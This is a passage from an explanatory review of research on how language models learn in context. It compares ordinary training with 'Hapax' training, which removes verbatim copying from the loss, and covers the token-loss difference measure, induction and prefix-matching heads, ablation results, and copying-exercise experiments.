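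With the answer excluded from the prompt, the Hapax model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks that showed a significant difference. This count overstates its advantage because the test favors models that avoid repetition, just as the ordinary test favors models that repeat. On reviews, the Hapax model's accuracy more than doubled when the right label was missing from the prompt. The reviews were no easier, so the model was probably avoiding words that had followed the same cue earlier. Because there are only two classes, all five demonstrations had the wrong label, and a model could get every review right by giving the opposite label without reading the review.

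The comparison is fairest on tasks where excluding the answer changes little. The Hapax model scored about 12 points higher on capitals and 23 points higher on past tenses, and it also did better on plurals and several translation tasks. These gains are strong evidence that the models did not need training in verbatim copying to learn such tasks.

These results are weaker evidence that copying gets in the way of learning. Because the loss is averaged over fewer tokens, each remaining token counts about 46% more than in ordinary training. The Hapax model's training may simply have put more weight on predictions that these tasks also require.

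### What the token-loss difference measures

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. Yin and Steinhardt later named this the *token-loss difference*. It does not show how a model uses its context.

Verbatim copying alone can produce a large token-loss difference, because later tokens have more earlier text to match. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of tokens at position 50 and 35% at position 500 complete a repeated pair, and that learning to copy lowers a model's loss on each of these tokens by 1.6 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.16 nats at position 50 and by 0.56 nats at position 500. The token-loss difference rises by 0.40 nats, although the model has learned only to repeat pairs. That rise is about the size of the jump in real models.

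Sahin and colleagues trained two more pairs of 1-billion-parameter models from different random starting points. In the ordinary models, the difference reached 0.45 nats by step 1,600 and then settled at 0.42. At about 2.1 million tokens per step, step 1,600 comes after roughly 3.4 billion tokens, within the window in which Olsson and colleagues had seen the same jump. In the Hapax models, the difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative. The measure includes the repeated pairs, which are more common late in a text and which these models had learned not to predict, so a negative value does not necessarily mean that context was useless to them.

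Sahin and colleagues then kept only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token completed a repeated pair. On these texts, the ordinary model improved gradually and did not differ significantly from the Hapax model. The sudden rise therefore reflects the start of verbatim copying, while other uses of context develop more slowly.

On the abstractive tasks, when the demonstrations did not include the answer, accuracy stayed below 3% until step 3,000 in both the ordinary and Hapax models, then rose in both together. This suggests that the burst of copying in ordinary models around step 1,600 did not prepare them for these tasks. The Hapax models had no such burst, so they should otherwise have started later or learned less.

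### The heads that formed anyway

Each 1-billion-parameter model has 128 attention heads. In the first ordinary model, 12 of them reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training, while only one did in the Hapax model. In the additional runs, the ordinary models had 8 and 9 such heads, and the Hapax models had 1 and 2.

Several of the remaining heads also did the opposite of copying. The researchers took the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and, one head at a time, replaced each head's output with its average on ordinary text. In the Hapax model, replacing six of the ten made the repeated token *more* probable, so these six had been suppressing the token they attended to. In the ordinary model, replacing two of the ten had this effect. The suppression resembles the behaviour of L10H7 in GPT-2, and we should expect it from training in which the previous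 continuation is always wrong.

Prefix matching may survive in the Hapax model because the components it relies on have other uses. A model needs information about the previous token to assemble words that span several tokens. Sahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained ordinary model and inserted it into the untrained version of the same model. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that scored at least 0.10 were also among the five strongest at the end of ordinary training. Some heads apparently have a bias towards prefix matching before training, and the information from previous-token heads is enough to bring it out.

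Function-vector heads and concept induction heads also formed in the Hapax model, but the two models do not seem to depend on the same components. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero and did less damage to the Hapax model. Ablating only the ordinary model would have suggested that few-shot learning requires these two heads, but a model trained differently depends on them much less.

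### How far the result reaches

The Hapax model copied less but did not stop copying, so the experiment cannot rule out that a small amount of induction early in training is enough to help other abilities develop. The evidence supports a weaker developmental link between copying and abstractive learning than many researchers had assumed, but it does not show that there is no link.

The stricter version comes closer to removing copying. Its accuracy on naming capitals was about the same as the ordinary model's, at 29.1% compared with 29.6%, and it did better on all five translation tasks where the difference was significant. But its average accuracy on abstractive tasks was only 10.9%. Among tasks with a significant difference, it beat the ordinary model on 7 of 24, or on 16 of 26 with the answer excluded. Accuracy on plurals fell from 63.9% to 23.4%. This version lost more than half of its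 training signal, including many tokens that literal copying could not have predicted, so the poor results may come from the lost signal, the lack of copying, or both.

The finding also holds at 2.8 billion parameters. Among abstractive tasks with a significant difference, the Hapax model did better on 19 of 27, and on all 29 when the answer was excluded. The researchers did not train the stricter version at this size. Both sizes are small by current standards, and the training was short. The ordinary 1-billion-parameter model gave the right antonym less than 1% of the time. Its training ended at about step 20,000, not long after the point where strong function-vector heads appeared in the Pythia models, which were trained for 143,000 steps. A dependence on induction that develops later, or only in more capable models, would not show up in these results.

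### Adding practice at copying

If learning to copy helps a model learn in context, extra practice at copying might help it develop that ability sooner. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters and mixed short copying exercises into the training text. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. At the start of training, an exercise had a 50% chance of appearing before each ordinary text, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end. Every model of a given size trained with the same amount of computation.

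At the two smaller sizes, the models trained with the exercises had slightly more induction heads, and these appeared in earlier layers, but the models were not consistently better at few-shot tasks. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text had stronger induction heads and did best on a set of 19 simple tasks, some of them extractive. Because the exercises did not strengthen induction heads at that size, the comparison is weak evidence about whether stronger heads would help. The exercises also replaced some ordinary text in training, which may have cancelled a small benefit.

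Sabry and Belz then removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. On the 19 tasks, this lowered the accuracy of the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model by a relative 19.5%, compared with 14.5% for the model trained on copying. Removing random heads lowered it by 4.0% and 2.6%, respectively. Training on copying had not made the model more dependent on its strongest induction heads. The model may have relied on a larger number of induction heads instead, but the researchers examined only finished models, so they could not trace how this developed.

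### Wrong labels, distractors and loops

Sahin and colleagues did not test their models on demonstrations with wrong labels or on prompts with distractors. Their closest test was the sentiment task with the answer excluded from the demonstrations, which all share one label, as in Liu's prompts. The ordinary model with 2.8 billion parameters got 20.6% of these reviews right, and the Hapax model got 86.7%. But the demonstrations are labeled correctly, and the Hapax model's tendency to avoid repetition could account for much of its success. A test with permuted labels would be harder to pass by avoiding repetition, because both labels would appear in the prompt.

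Sahin and colleagues examined loops only indirectly, through a small check of fluency. They gave the ordinary and Hapax models the first 20 tokens of various texts and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate 100 continuations from each. It rated 84% of the ordinary model's continuations as not fluent, and rated the Hapax model's as somewhat fluent 70% more often than the ordinary model's. In the examples they print, the ordinary model soon repeats itself, while the Hapax model continues the story. They did not count how often either model looped, and fluency ratings measure looping only indirectly. Less looping would fit the experiments of Li and colleagues, who reduced repetition by blocking attention to repeated words during training.

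Hapax training may only partly reduce the effect of distractors, because the masking rule excludes only repeated pairs from the loss. A single word that returns after a different neighbour still counts, like the last "mill" in the example. Words that have appeared once in a text are more likely to appear again, so a Hapax model can still lower its loss by raising their scores. Contextual entrainment by a random word such as "Promotion" doesn't need a repeated pair, so it could survive this training largely intact.
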